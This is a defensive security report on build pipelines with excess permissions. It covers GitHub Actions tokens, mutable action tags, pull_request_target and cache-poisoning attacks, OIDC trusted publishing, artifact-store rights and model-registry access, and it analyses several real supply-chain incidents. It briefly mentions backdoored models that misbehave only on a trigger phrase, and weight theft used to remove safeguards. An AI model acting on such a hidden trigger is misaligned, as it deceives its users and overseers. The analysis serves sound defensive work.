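# Compromised build pipelines with excess access: what narrower permissions would have prevented

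## What a build pipeline can reach, and why it resembles an insider

A build pipeline is the automated system that tests, builds and publishes software, or a machine-learning model, whenever someone changes the code. Engineers often call it CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery. Because it runs unattended, it needs its own credentials, such as passwords for internal services, keys that sign a release, and permission to upload to the place where customers download the product. An intruder who takes control of the pipeline can use them all. In 2020, intruders in the build system of the software company SolarWinds used it to alter the company's own product. According to Vanderlee and Carrera's *Batten Down Your Packages* (2026), a guide from Google's threat analysts, attacks on closed products remain rare, but very large campaigns through open-source packages expanded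 significantly in 2025 and early 2026.

A pipeline needs some of this access to work, but many pipelines have much more than they need. An organisation could remove the excess without stopping any builds, though it is less clear whether that would have stopped the attacks.

### From a code change to a release

Many of the recent attacks involve GitHub Actions, the pipeline service of the code-hosting site GitHub, and its terms apply well enough to other services. A project on GitHub keeps its code in a repository, which records each change as a commit. The repository also holds a workflow, a text file that lists what the pipeline should do and when. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2026) explains how these parts fit together.

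Suppose a developer fixes a bug in a software library and opens a pull request, which is a proposal that the project adopt the change. The pull request is a trigger, an event that starts a workflow. GitHub sends the workflow's jobs to machines called runners. Each job runs on one runner and consists of steps, each of which is a single command or ready-made component. Steps run in sequence and share the runner's disk, while jobs run in parallel on separate runners unless the workflow makes one wait for another. In this example, a single job fetches the code, installs the packages the library depends on and runs the tests. The tests pass, and a maintainer reads the change and merges it. The merge triggers another job, which builds the package, signs it and uploads it to an artifact store, the service that holds built packages, container images or installers and serves them to users. If the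 product were a model, the job would upload it to a model registry, which holds versions of the weights and records which version is approved for use.

To sign and upload its output, the job needs secrets, which are credentials such as passwords, tokens or keys that the project has made available to the pipeline. GitHub supplies clean virtual machines as runners and deletes them after use, but an organisation can also run jobs on its own hardware. GitHub's security guidance warns that hostile code can persist on such a machine from one job to the next, and that one machine may serve many repositories.

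### The repository token

GitHub also issues every job a credential, a repository token named GITHUB_TOKEN, which lets the job download the code, comment on a pull request, push a commit or publish a package. The token expires when the job ends. Moazen and colleagues list 16 kinds of content that the token's permissions cover, most of which a project can set to read, write or none. They rate write access to the code as a critical risk, because the holder can plant a backdoor, and write access to packages as a high risk.

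A project can set these permissions for a whole workflow or for one job, but not for a single step. Moazen and colleagues show the consequence with a job adapted from a real project. The first step fetches the code and needs read access to it. The second finds which files a pull request changed and needs read access to pull requests. The third comments on the pull request and needs write access to pull requests. All three steps get that write access, so an attacker who took over the second step could use it to approve pull requests. According to GitHub's documentation, a third-party component can read the token even if the workflow never passes it.

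Secrets spread through a job in much the same way, because its steps share one execution context on one machine. GitHub says a single compromised component would have access to all the secrets configured on the repository and might be able to write to the repository as well. Developers could put each step in its own job, but the steps would no longer share files, so developers would have to pass data between them explicitly. That makes the workflow harder to maintain, and few people would do it for a minor job such as linting documentation.

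### Other people's code, by tag or by hash

The ready-made components, called actions, are reusable pieces of code, often written by outsiders, that a workflow runs as steps. In *A trust checklist for GitHub Actions*, Houwing (2026) describes a reference to an action as an instruction to execute someone else's code, and thinks it gets considerably less scrutiny than a product dependency.

The way a workflow refers to an action determines which code runs. Most people use a tag, a readable label such as "v3" that the action's owner attaches to a commit and can later move to a different one. Owners have good reason to move tags, because a bug fix then reaches every user without any of them having to change their workflow. The stricter choice is the full commit hash, a long string computed from the commit's contents. Different contents give a different hash, so a workflow that specifies the full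 hash runs the same code every time.

On 19 March 2026, an attacker with stolen credentials redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, which runs the security scanner Trivy inside pipelines. Workflows that used those tags ran the attacker's code without their users changing a line. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references*, the malicious code ran first and then let the real scan proceed, so every affected workflow looked normal.

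Hashes also have drawbacks. GitHub's alert service does not warn about a vulnerable action if the workflow refers to it by hash, and an action pinned by hash may itself call other actions by tag, where the user doesn't see them. Lockfiles, a newer feature, address the second problem by recording the exact commit of every action, including nested ones, while the workflow keeps its readable tags. GitHub (2026) made lockfiles generally available on 28 October, and projects can adopt them one workflow at a time. When it announced the preview two weeks earlier, GitHub (2026) cautioned that locking a dependency does not determine whether it is safe. Locking also does not change what the code can reach once it runs.

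### How a stranger's change can run with the project's authority

Anyone with a GitHub account can copy, or fork, a public repository and open a pull request from the fork. Testing that pull request means running code that nobody on the project has read. For that reason, GitHub gives jobs started by the usual trigger, pull_request, a read-only token and no stored secrets.

The similarly named pull_request_target trigger gives the job the project's secrets and a token that can write. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this was meant to be safe because the workflow comes from the project's own main branch, so only trusted code runs by default. The job can label a stranger's pull request, for example, without touching the stranger's code. The risk arises when a developer wants to test that code with access to a secret, perhaps because the tests need a private registry,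 and adds an instruction to fetch the code. Fetching it is harmless, but building or testing it executes the stranger's code with the project's credentials. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, stress that the maintainers who made this mistake were not careless, since "the unsafe version is one line away from the safe one".

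An attacker can sometimes get a malicious package published just by posting a comment. Fiedler and Larson, who work on security at the Python Software Foundation, describe how this happened in April 2026 to elementary-data, a package on the Python index PyPI. One of the project's workflows inserted the text of comments directly into a command, so an attacker's comment ran as code, with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker used the token to add a malicious file and a release tag, and the project's own release pipeline then built and published the package.

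Attackers can also take a less direct route through the build cache, a shared store of downloaded packages and intermediate results that saves each run from starting afresh. Until June 2026, a workflow that a stranger could influence could write to the main branch's cache, and a trusted workflow would later restore the planted entry and run it with greater permissions. In December 2024, attackers poisoned the Ultralytics project's cache and so got malicious releases onto PyPI. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows started by untrusted triggers would have read-only access to the cache.

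GitHub restricted how the trigger can be used in the same year. Since June, the current version of its standard action for fetching code does not fetch a stranger's pull request into these privileged workflows unless a developer opts out. GitHub (2026) acknowledges that other ways of fetching the code still work, and that the change does not cover workflows started by comments. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories would block the trigger entirely unless a policy explicitly allowed it. Private repositories, where companies keep most of their own code, are exempt.

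### The machine insider

Security teams worry about insiders because an employee with a valid password does not have to break in. A pipeline under someone else's control poses much the same problem. This report uses "machine insider" to mean a non-human identity whose legitimate access would let whoever controls it do as much damage as an insider. *Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026) also treats stolen pipeline credentials as an insider problem. GitHub wrote in July 2026 that attacks on open-source projects commonly begin through a maintainer's account, which belongs to a human insider, or through the project's workflows, which belong to a machine insider.

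A compromised build pipeline resembles an insider first because it holds valid credentials. An upload made with the pipeline's real publishing token passes every identity check. If the pipeline publishes a release every week, people also have little reason to question one more. They might question an accountant's activity at three in the morning, but activity at that hour is normal for a machine that runs whenever a developer somewhere pushes a commit.

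A pipeline also differs from an insider in ways that matter. It has no motives, so deterrence doesn't work on it, and it can't be interviewed or reference-checked before it receives credentials. A release engineer told to publish a package with a strange new file in it might ask why, whereas a pipeline just executes the step. An organisation can instead vet the people and code able to change what the pipeline runs, but there are often more of them than anyone has counted. By default, every user with write access to a repository can start its workflows, as GitHub (2026) noted when it introduced rules to restrict this, and the same users can read every secret configured there. The developers of every third-party action the pipeline uses can also change what it runs, as can strangers if the project has chosen the wrong trigger.

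Once a build pipeline is running an attacker's code, stronger defenses against outside entry no longer help. Limiting how much one identity can do alone contains the damage, as it does with a dishonest employee. The resemblance is in the control that works, since most of these attacks are carried out by outsiders with stolen credentials, and "insider" is the wrong word for the attackers themselves.

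A build pipeline is in one respect easier to confine than an employee, because its duties are written down in a file. Someone can read the workflow and work out which permissions each step needs. Those permissions can depend on what starts the job. Moazen and colleagues found that the action that lists changed files needs to read pull requests when a pull request starts the job, but needs no permission when a push does.

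### Reading secrets and writing what others run

An identity's reach is the set of actions it may perform on objects, such as reading a particular repository or overwriting a particular package. Excess access is the part of that reach that its task does not need. For any past incident, we can ask what would have happened if the identity had lacked its excess access and everything else had been the same. The attack would have failed (prevented), done less harm (limited) or gone ahead as before (not affected).

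What narrower permissions would have prevented depends a good deal on whether the attacker used read or write access. Read access exposes secrets, unreleased code and model weights, while write access lets an attacker change what other people will run. OpenSSF, an industry body for open-source security, counts a workflow as privileged if it has access to secrets, has write permission on any GitHub resource, or can produce a sensitive artifact such as a release.

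If an attacker uses read access to steal a password, the organisation can replace it within the hour. It cannot make stolen model weights useless in the same way, because the thief's copy works as well as the original. Write access can harm people who may never have heard of the pipeline, and withdrawing a malicious release does not fix the machines that have already installed it. Moazen and colleagues rate reading the code as a low risk, but their ratings cover public repositories, where anyone can already read it, and they call those ratings a lower bound for private ones. For an AI developer whose main asset is a file of weights, read access may well be more dangerous than write access.

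An intruder can also use read access to gain write access, and the reverse. Reading a publishing token lets the intruder publish releases, and writing to a workflow lets the intruder run code that reads the secrets. Vanderlee and Carrera describe a criminal group that worked this way from February to May 2026. In some of its attacks, the group obtained secrets and write permissions through pull_request_target, and it typically used the packages it had compromised to steal more credentials. Stolen data was easy to send out because GitHub's hosted runners did not restrict outbound network traffic, as GitHub acknowledged in its 2026 security roadmap.

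### Why excess access accumulates

Excess access accumulates mostly because nobody notices it. A job with ten unnecessary permissions still passes its tests, whereas a missing permission makes the job fail at once and annoys a developer.

Shared secrets are one source of excess access. GitHub's roadmap describes secrets as attached to a whole repository or organisation, and says credentials "flow broadly by default" where one workflow reuses another. A key that someone added for the release job is then available to a workflow that checks spelling. In the roadmap, GitHub promised secrets bound to a particular branch or workflow.

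Broad defaults also give pipelines excess access. According to OpenSSF, in projects created before February 2023, a workflow that declares no permissions gets write access to everything unless the project has configured it otherwise. The real workflow behind Moazen and colleagues' three-step example declares none. Developers who do declare permissions can set them for a job but not for its individual steps, so some steps get more access than they use. Moazen and colleagues judged 46.3% of the jobs in their sample overprivileged.

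The repository token covers only its own repository, so a developer whose pipeline job has to work across several may create a personal access token and store it as a secret. These tokens are long-lived and can outlast both the task they were made for and the developer's time at the company. Vanderlee and Carrera advise replacing them with identities whose credentials expire in minutes, and GitHub advises projects to review their secrets periodically and delete those they no longer need. This advice is sound but tedious to follow, because someone has to check that nothing still depends on the old token, and a mistake can break a release.

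### An invented example: a test pipeline at an AI developer

Suppose a company trains speech-recognition models and keeps its code in a private repository. Whenever someone at the company proposes a change, a test pipeline loads a small model, transcribes a few recordings and compares the results with known transcripts.

| Object | What the tests need | What the pipeline holds |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Read one repository | Read and write, because the repository dates from 2021 and the workflow declares no permissions |
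| Test result | Mark the change as passed or failed | The same |
| Model registry | Read one small test model | Read all weights and change which version is approved, through a key shared with the release pipeline |
| Package index | Download packages | Download and publish, through a token that an engineer made for a launch in 2024 |
| Cloud storage | Read one folder of recordings | Read and delete all training data, through an organisation-wide secret |

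Suppose the tests use a third-party action that tidies up log files, and an intruder moves its version tag to malicious code. On the next run, that code can copy the unreleased weights, publish a tampered package under the company's name and mark a faulty model as approved. If the company had cut the pipeline's access back to the middle column, the code could still copy the repository, the test model and the recordings. It could also report a pass for a change that failed, and the bad change would get in if the company merges changes based on that result alone.

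## How access to an artifact store can be narrowed

The test pipeline in the invented example held a token that could publish packages, although its tests only downloaded them. An artifact store's owner can narrow such access with rules that limit which workflows may obtain a credential and what the credential permits. Changing the pipeline's layout can also reduce how much other code runs alongside the credential. We can work out the effect of each measure in advance if we assume that the store enforces its rules correctly and that no attacker controls an administrator's account.

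### How a job proves its identity

The older way to let a pipeline upload is to create a token at the store and save it as a secret in the repository. Anyone who copies the token can use it from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it. GitHub introduced an alternative for cloud deployments in 2021, according to *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026). It uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), an open standard for proving identity with signed tokens. The project stores no password for the cloud service because GitHub confirms the workflow's identity with a signed token each time it runs.

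The exchange takes a few seconds. The workflow file must first give the job permission to request an identity token. The job requests one from GitHub, which returns a short signed text containing facts about the run. The job sends this text to the store or to the cloud provider that hosts it. The store or provider verifies GitHub's signature, checks that the token has not expired, and compares the facts in it with conditions the store's owner set beforehand. If all three checks pass, the job receives a temporary credential, which it uses to upload its package.

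Engineers call these facts claims. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists two dozen beyond the standard ones. They include the repository, the branch or tag, the event that started the run, the workflow file and its exact commit, the account that triggered the run, and whether the runner belongs to GitHub or to the organisation. Another claim gives the environment, a deployment target such as "Production" that can have its own secrets and required reviewers.

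Owners typically set conditions on two standard claims, the audience and the subject. The audience identifies the token's intended recipient and defaults to the address of the account or organisation that owns the repository. The subject is a string GitHub builds from the repository's name and some context about the run. For a job on the main branch of octo-repo, it is `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/main`. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the secrets manager HashiCorp Vault write the condition differently, but all can require this string.

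Letting pipelines upload to a package registry with such a token is called trusted publishing. npm, the main JavaScript package registry, supports it, and in April 2026 extended it to pipelines on CircleCI, a competitor of GitHub Actions. GitHub, which runs npm, calls removing long-lived credentials from pipelines "the number one thing you can do to disrupt these attacks".

When a pipeline publishes with short-lived credentials, an attacker who copies the repository's stored secrets finds no publishing token among them. An attacker who copies a temporary credential can use it only until it expires, which happens within minutes according to Vanderlee and Carrera. But if an attacker's code is already running in a job that is allowed to request a token, it can request one like any other code in that job, and a malicious upload takes seconds. Attackers have compromised the pipeline of TanStack,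 a family of JavaScript libraries, even though it used short-lived credentials.

### Conditions that admit the wrong workflow

With OIDC, a store grants access to workflows that satisfy a condition instead of to anyone who has a password, and an owner can easily write a condition that is too loose. Every workflow on GitHub's public service gets its tokens from the same issuer. A store that checked only for a valid GitHub signature would therefore accept a workflow in a stranger's repository, which is why GitHub tells owners they must define at least one condition.

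| Condition at the store | Jobs that can obtain the credential |
|---|---|
| Valid GitHub signature | Any job on GitHub that can request a token |
| The same, and owner is octo-org | Such jobs in every repository of the organisation |
| Repository is octo-repo | Such jobs in that repository, on any branch |
| Repository and main branch | Such jobs on the main branch, whichever workflow they belong to |
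| Repository and Production environment | Jobs that name the environment and pass its approval rules |
| Repository, environment and one reusable workflow | Jobs that also run through that approved workflow file |

The fourth row is easy to misread because the default subject includes the branch but not the workflow file. A condition written for the release workflow therefore also admits a spelling checker on the same branch, if the checker's job has permission to request a token. An owner can distinguish the two by adding a claim to the subject that gives the path of a reusable workflow, which is a workflow file that other workflows call. An organisation might keep one reviewed release workflow and accept uploads only from jobs that run through it.

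When a job names an environment, the default subject contains the environment instead of the branch, so requiring "Production" in the subject does not by itself limit which branch the code can come from. To limit it, the project has to restrict the branches in the environment's settings, or the store's owner has to require the branch as a separate claim where the cloud provider allows it.

Until recently, the subject identified a repository only by its name and its owner's name. If an organisation gave up its name, someone else could register it and create a repository with the same subject, and a store that still had the old condition would grant that repository access. GitHub closed this gap for repositories created after 15 July 2026, whose subjects include permanent numeric identifiers for the owner and the repository. Older repositories keep the previous format unless they opt in or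 someone renames or transfers them. The subject then changes, and uploads may fail until the owner updates the condition.

A large organisation that doesn't want to maintain a separate condition for each of a thousand repositories can label them, for example by business unit, and have GitHub copy the labels into the identity token. A store can then accept every repository labelled "payments", but anyone allowed to edit the label can admit a repository. If a label has several values, GitHub joins them with commas and suggests searching the resulting text for the required value. A search for "prod" that doesn't match whole values would also accept "nonprod".

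Trigger.dev, a service that runs background tasks for software developers, adopted stricter conditions in November 2026. Arderne (2026) explains in *Trusted publishing for GitHub Actions* that a customer selects a repository, can limit deployment to one branch, tag or environment, and can pin the numeric identifiers. Trigger.dev lets workflows started by a pull request deploy to preview copies but not to staging or production, and it does not support the risky pull_request_target trigger. These rules keep unaccepted proposals out of staging and production, but they still admit bad code that someone has merged into the main branch.

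### Secrets for services that still need them

Some artifact stores accept only a stored token, so a project that uses them has to limit who can read the token. GitHub's documentation page *Secrets* describes three places to keep a secret such as a token: an organisation, which can share it among many repositories; a single repository; or an environment within a repository. A workflow receives a secret only if its file explicitly includes it. This guards against accidents more than attacks, since anyone who can edit the workflow file can include the secret.

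The scoped secrets that GitHub promised in its March 2026 roadmap would be more precise. A project could bind a credential to a branch, an environment, a workflow file or a trusted reusable workflow, and an altered or unexpected workflow would not receive it. A workflow that calls another would no longer pass on its secrets automatically. These limits on stored secrets would be similar to the conditions a careful owner can already set with OIDC, although the secret itself would still be worth stealing.

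GitHub aimed to preview scoped secrets within three to six months and release the finished feature at six months, in September 2026. It had published no release notice for them by early December, so a project that wants to tie a secret to more than a repository still has to rely on environments. Other items from the same roadmap did ship. Rules about who and what may start a workflow became generally available on 17 September, and lockfiles followed in October.

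The roadmap also promised that write access to a repository would no longer include the power to manage its secrets. GitHub (2025) had already let organisations define custom roles with separate permissions to manage secrets, runners and environments. An organisation could use such a role to let someone manage secrets without making them a full administrator, but the new roles did not take that power away from people who already had write access.

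### Reading, creating, overwriting and deleting

The store's permissions determine what a job can do with its credential. "Write access" usually combines several rights that allow different kinds of damage. Creating a new version affects users only when they update. Overwriting a version changes what users get under a name they already rely on. Deleting one breaks the builds that depend on it. A job that can change the store's access policy may be able to grant itself the other rights.

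Amazon's store for container images, Elastic Container Registry (ECR), has separate permissions for most of these. A job needs `PutImage` to finish an upload, `BatchDeleteImage` to delete images, and `SetRepositoryPolicy` to change who has which permissions on the repository. `PutImage` covers both creating a tag, the readable label on an image, and moving an existing tag to a different image. The owner can allow only the first by turning on tag immutability, which makes ECR reject any upload under a tag that already exists.

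The protection from immutable tags depends on the job's other permissions. A job with `PutImageTagMutability` can turn immutability off, overwrite the image and turn it back on. A job that can upload and delete can replace the image by deleting it and uploading another under the same tag. A release job meant only to create images should therefore have `PutImage` and the minor permissions needed for an upload, in a repository with immutable tags, and none of the permissions that would let it get around immutability.

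Create-only access matters because users can protect themselves against a new version more easily than against a changed old one. A user who waits a day before installing anything new will often avoid a malicious release. In March 2026, attackers who had taken over a maintainer's account published malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript package with over 100 million weekly downloads, and npm removed them within three hours, according to Vanderlee and Carrera. They recommend waiting at least 24 hours. Since July, GitHub's update service Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. But waiting doesn't protect someone who installed version 2.1 a year ago if an attacker can replace that version's contents.

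The boundary between creating and overwriting isn't always obvious. A release on PyPI can consist of several files, for example one for each operating system, and an uploader could once add a file to a years-old release. This only creates a file, but a user who had pinned that release might then receive the new file. Since July 2026, PyPI has refused additions to releases more than 14 days old. Vanderlee and Carrera say the rule stops a thief with a publishing token from poisoning old releases that users have pinned, as happened to the packages LiteLLM and Telnyx.

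npm divides the right to publish in a different way. A job can upload a version to a holding area, known as staging, and a maintainer then has to approve its release with two-factor authentication. In September 2026, as GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) announced, npm began to issue tokens that can stage a version but cannot publish it directly. npm plans to stop accepting direct publication with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication in January 2027, so projects that cannot yet use trusted publishing have a reason to switch.

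A stage-only token still lets its holder deprecate versions, which attaches a warning to them, and move dist-tags, the labels such as "latest" that determine which version users get when they don't request a specific one. An attacker with such a token could not release malware alone, but could point "latest" back to an old version with a known security hole without a maintainer's approval. GitHub advises projects to guard these tokens as carefully as any other write token.

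Sometimes a job has excess access because the service offers no narrower permission. Until early 2026, even a carefully configured project on GitHub had to give a workflow write access to the repository's contents, including its source code, so that the workflow could record metadata about a built artifact. GitHub's *New fine-grained permission for artifact metadata is now generally available* (2026) announced a permission for the metadata alone and gave projects until 3 February to switch.

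### Counting the excess

Suppose a company keeps 200 packages in one store, and its release job has a token that can read, create, overwrite and delete in all of them. If we count each action on each package as one permission, the token grants 4 × 200 = 800 permissions. The job needs only one of these, to create new versions of a single package, so the other 799 are excess.

Let R be the set of pairs that the token permits and N the set that the task needs. Because N lies within R, the excess is R with N removed, and its size is |R| − |N| = 800 − 1 = 799. The company can cut more of this excess by limiting the token to the one package than by limiting it to creating versions. The first option keeps all four rights and leaves 4 pairs, 3 of them excess, while the second keeps all 200 packages in range and leaves 200 pairs, 199 of them excess.

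The count gives every pair equal weight, so it does not measure danger. Reading a public package counts as much as overwriting one that a hospital runs. Suppose 199 of the packages have 100 users each and the remaining one, which the release job publishes, has a million. If the company removes 799 of the 800 pairs, a cut of 99.9%, an attacker who controls the job can still send a malicious update to a million of the 1,019,900 users, or 98%.

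The rights to delete and create can also combine to allow overwriting, as they do in ECR, so removing only the overwrite pair achieves little. A right to change the access policy would add just one pair per package to the count, but its holder could use it to regain everything the company had taken away. An organisation can use the count to find tokens that deserve attention, but must then check what the remaining pairs allow.

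### Building in one job and publishing in another

A typical build installs hundreds of packages, some of which run scripts during installation, and calls third-party actions. If the same job also publishes the result, any of that code could access the publishing credential.

A project can avoid this by splitting the work into two jobs. The build job fetches the source, installs what it needs and produces the package, but cannot publish or request an identity token. The publishing job runs on a fresh runner and only obtains the credential and uploads the finished file, without installing dependencies or running any part of the package. The project should review the exact commit of any third-party action the publishing job calls. An administrator can now enforce the use of recorded commits through a GitHub policy that makes lockfiles mandatory.

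Splitting the build and publishing jobs stops malicious code in a dependency from taking the publishing credential, publishing the company's other packages or choosing when to release. The code can still alter the file that the build job hands over, and the publishing job will upload the altered file.

A shared build cache can still undo the separation between the jobs. According to Houwing, the security researcher Adnan Khan demonstrated in 2024 that even a workflow with a read-only token and no secrets could poison the cache and so attack a release workflow. A publishing job that restores no cache avoids this problem without relying on GitHub's later restrictions.

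Trigger.dev moves the build out of the customer's pipeline. According to Arderne, its build server does the whole build, and the deployment tool on the runner never receives an API key or the project's environment variables. A compromised runner therefore has less to steal, but it can still submit the wrong source code. The customer also now depends on the security of Trigger.dev's build server.

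A project can put a person between the two jobs by requiring a reviewer's approval before any job enters the Production environment, or by using npm's staging area. GitHub says staged publishing cuts the chain of attack from a pipeline to the distribution of malware. That is right for a release nobody planned, because a maintainer who is asked to approve an unknown version has good reason to refuse. It is less convincing when an attacker alters a release the maintainer is expecting, because the version number and timing will be right, and few people will take apart a compiled file before they approve it.

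The approval also has to come from someone the pipeline cannot impersonate. GitHub once let workflows approve pull requests, and a workflow's approval could satisfy a rule that required one approval. Houwing notes that in 2022 GitHub added a setting to prevent this but left the permissive option on by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. Two-factor authentication on npm is harder to get around from inside a pipeline because the maintainer holds the second factor.

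Projects can restrict who starts a release as well as who approves it. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* that GitHub's new execution rules can apply to a single workflow file, so a team can let only a named group run its deployment workflow while still letting every contributor run the tests. An attacker with a stolen contributor account could then no longer start a release directly, but could still propose bad code for someone else to release. Before enforcing a rule, enterprise customers can run it in a trial mode that records what it would have blocked.

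In 2023, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA also issued joint advice on defending CI/CD environments, recommending minimal use of long-term credentials, least-privilege access and a second person's approval for code changes. These measures slow down software releases. An approval step makes little difference to a project that publishes once a month, but a project that publishes every night needs someone available each night to approve the release, or must publish without human approval.

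### What a provenance attestation certifies

A store's permissions determine who may upload a file, but they don't show where the file came from. A provenance attestation supplies some of this information in a signed record that identifies the artifact by its hash and lists the source repository, commit and build process that produced it. A user's software can check that the downloaded file's hash matches the one in the record, verify the signature, and confirm that the repository and build service are the expected ones.

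SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from OpenSSF, is the usual standard for provenance records, which state where a package came from. Its build levels reflect how hard the record is to forge. At Build Level 1, a record exists, but it may be unsigned and easy to fake. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that generates and signs the record, so the check will fail if an attacker later alters the package or the record. Level 3 also requires the service to keep separate builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key out of reach of the steps that the project defines. Malicious code in a Level 3 build should therefore be unable to sign a false record.

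None of these levels certifies that the source code is harmless. Vanderlee and Carrera describe provenance as signed evidence that code comes from a verified source and that nobody has tampered with it. This covers tampering after the build, but not a malicious commit, a poisoned dependency or a bad file restored from a cache, because provenance can accurately record a build that used any of these. The project's own pipeline built the malicious elementary-data package, so an attestation for it would have correctly named the project's repository and pipeline.

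The US standards agency NIST's 2024 guidance on securing CI/CD pipelines, SP 800-204D, calls for evidence about the build environment, process and materials as well as the finished artifact. If a dependency turns out to be malicious, a company that recorded its build materials can find every package built with that dependency.

Provenance can stop an attack only if the store or the customer checks it. An attacker who steals a publishing token and uploads a package from a laptop will normally have no valid attestation from the project's build service. A store that requires an attestation would reject the upload, and a customer's installer that requires one would refuse to install the package. If neither checks, the missing attestation will only help investigators later.

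### Prevented, limited or not affected

The verdicts on actual incidents are based on comparing the attack as it happened with the same attack without the excess access of any identity the attackers controlled. The verdict is "prevented" if the attack required some of that excess access, "limited" if the attackers could have done part of the damage with the remaining access, and "not affected" if they used only access that the task needed or never relied on the pipeline's permissions.

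Narrowing an identity's access to the permissions its task needs can reduce the worst harm an attacker could do with it. No method can narrow access further, because removing any of those permissions would stop the task itself. A release job, for example, must be able to publish its package. If an attacker uses the job to publish malware, the store receives a request from the right identity, for the permitted action, on the right package, and has no rule that could distinguish it from a legitimate request.

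An organisation can reduce a pipeline's access below what its task requires only by changing the task. With npm's staging area, the pipeline only proposes a release, and the permission to publish moves to a person. If the build and the upload are split into separate jobs, the build job no longer needs permission to publish. In both cases that permission still exists, but it belongs either to a person, whom an attacker would have to deceive or impersonate, or to the upload job's identity, which runs less untrusted code.

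In the Ultralytics attack, the verdict depends on which access we remove. By Houwing's account, the project's own release workflow built the first two of the four malicious releases from the poisoned cache, and the attackers uploaded the other two with an unrevoked PyPI token. If the project had only revoked the token, the first two releases would still have gone out, so the harm would have been limited. If the workflow that the attackers first entered had also been unable to write to the shared cache, the release workflow would not have restored a poisoned cache, and the harm would have been prevented. Narrowing the release workflow's right to publish would not have stopped the first two releases, because the workflow was publishing the package it was meant to publish.

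"Prevented" here means only that narrower permissions would have stopped the attack as the attackers carried it out. If they had found the cache closed to them, they might have looked for another way in.

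## How access to a model registry can be narrowed

The speech-recognition company in the invented example gave its test pipeline a key that could read every model in its registry and change which version counted as approved. Many of the ways to narrow a publishing token would also work here, such as replacing the key with a short-lived identity or keeping it away from jobs that run untrusted code. But some permissions that hardly matter for a package are very important to restrict for a model.

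### Stealing a model and changing one

Many AI developers keep their weights private and sell only the use of the model, unlike the makers of public packages. Someone who copies those weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who studies weight security at the research organisation RAND, describes weights as the combined product of computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements. Nevo cites an estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $78 million.

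Tampering is also harder to spot in a model than in a program. A reviewer can compare two versions of a program line by line, but two versions of a model may differ in billions of numbers. An attacker could train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and ordinary tests would probably never include that phrase.

Model files are also very large. A checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, can take up a terabyte. Copying that much data takes time, which gives the defender a chance to intervene that they wouldn't have if a thief were copying a password.

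A registry also lets a team choose which version its users get without uploading anything. In MLflow, a widely used open-source registry, a team can attach an alias such as "@champion" to one version. If the software that serves the model always requests "@champion", whoever can move the alias decides what users get. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* explains that a model in a catalogue named "prod" does not necessarily serve production traffic, and that teams should use aliases to manage deployment. The right to add a version to "prod" may therefore be fairly harmless, unlike the right to move an alias.

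### What four pipeline tasks need

| Task | What the job does | Least access to the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Checks the code, using a tiny model with random weights | None |
| Evaluation | Runs one checkpoint on a benchmark | Read one version |
| Format conversion | Rewrites one checkpoint in another file format | Read one version and create one |
| Release | Makes an approved version the one users get | Change one alias, after approval |

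A unit test can create its own tiny model each time it runs. The speech company's tests need a slightly more realistic model because they transcribe real recordings. The company could keep that model beside the recordings and give the tests no access to the registry.

The evaluation job can write its scores somewhere else. The conversion job needs to add a file but not to replace the original. The release job doesn't need the weights, because it only moves a label, and the serving system can fetch the files with its own identity. In all four cases the limit is easy to describe, but registries vary a lot in whether they can enforce it.

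### Reading a single checkpoint

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, offers three kinds of access token. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, a "read" token gives read access to every repository its owner can read, including an organisation's private ones, and a "write" token also allows changes to any repository the owner can change. A fine-grained token can be limited to a specific model. Hugging Face recommends using only fine-grained tokens in production, and an organisation on a paid plan can reject the other two kinds or require an administrator to approve each new token.

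This limits a job to one model but not to one version, because a model's repository normally contains its whole history. Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization* describes narrower tokens for the underlying storage system, each of which works for a single repository and a single branch, tag or commit. But a job needs an ordinary Hugging Face token to request one, and it can use that same token to request access to a different version. A company that wants to expose only one checkpoint can more easily put each checkpoint in its own private repository.

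Hugging Face added support for short-lived workflow identities on 8 June 2026 (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). A workflow exchanges its identity for a credential much as it does with package registries, and the credential lasts an hour. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* describes two kinds of credential. One can write to a single repository. The other can only read, and only from gated repositories, whose owners decide who may download from them. It cannot read the credential owner's private repositories.

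Neither kind of credential fits a job that evaluates a company's own unreleased model. The company can store a fine-grained token that only reads that model, but the token works until someone revokes it. The one-hour credential also allows writing, which an evaluation job doesn't need, so an attacker in the job could replace the checkpoint. A company that worries mainly about theft might reasonably choose the one-hour credential anyway.

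In MLflow, access control works only if the administrator starts the server with authentication turned on. Even then, every account can read every model by default. MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* explains how an administrator can change that default. Since version 3.17, a role can also have different permissions for a model and its versions, but a permission on versions always covers all of them. MLflow rejects a permission for a single version because the server might enforce it when a request names that version but ignore it in a search.

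OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2660* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a search flaw in MLflow up to version 3.9.0. Any logged-in user could list every model's versions and the addresses their files came from, even if an administrator had correctly restricted the user's account.

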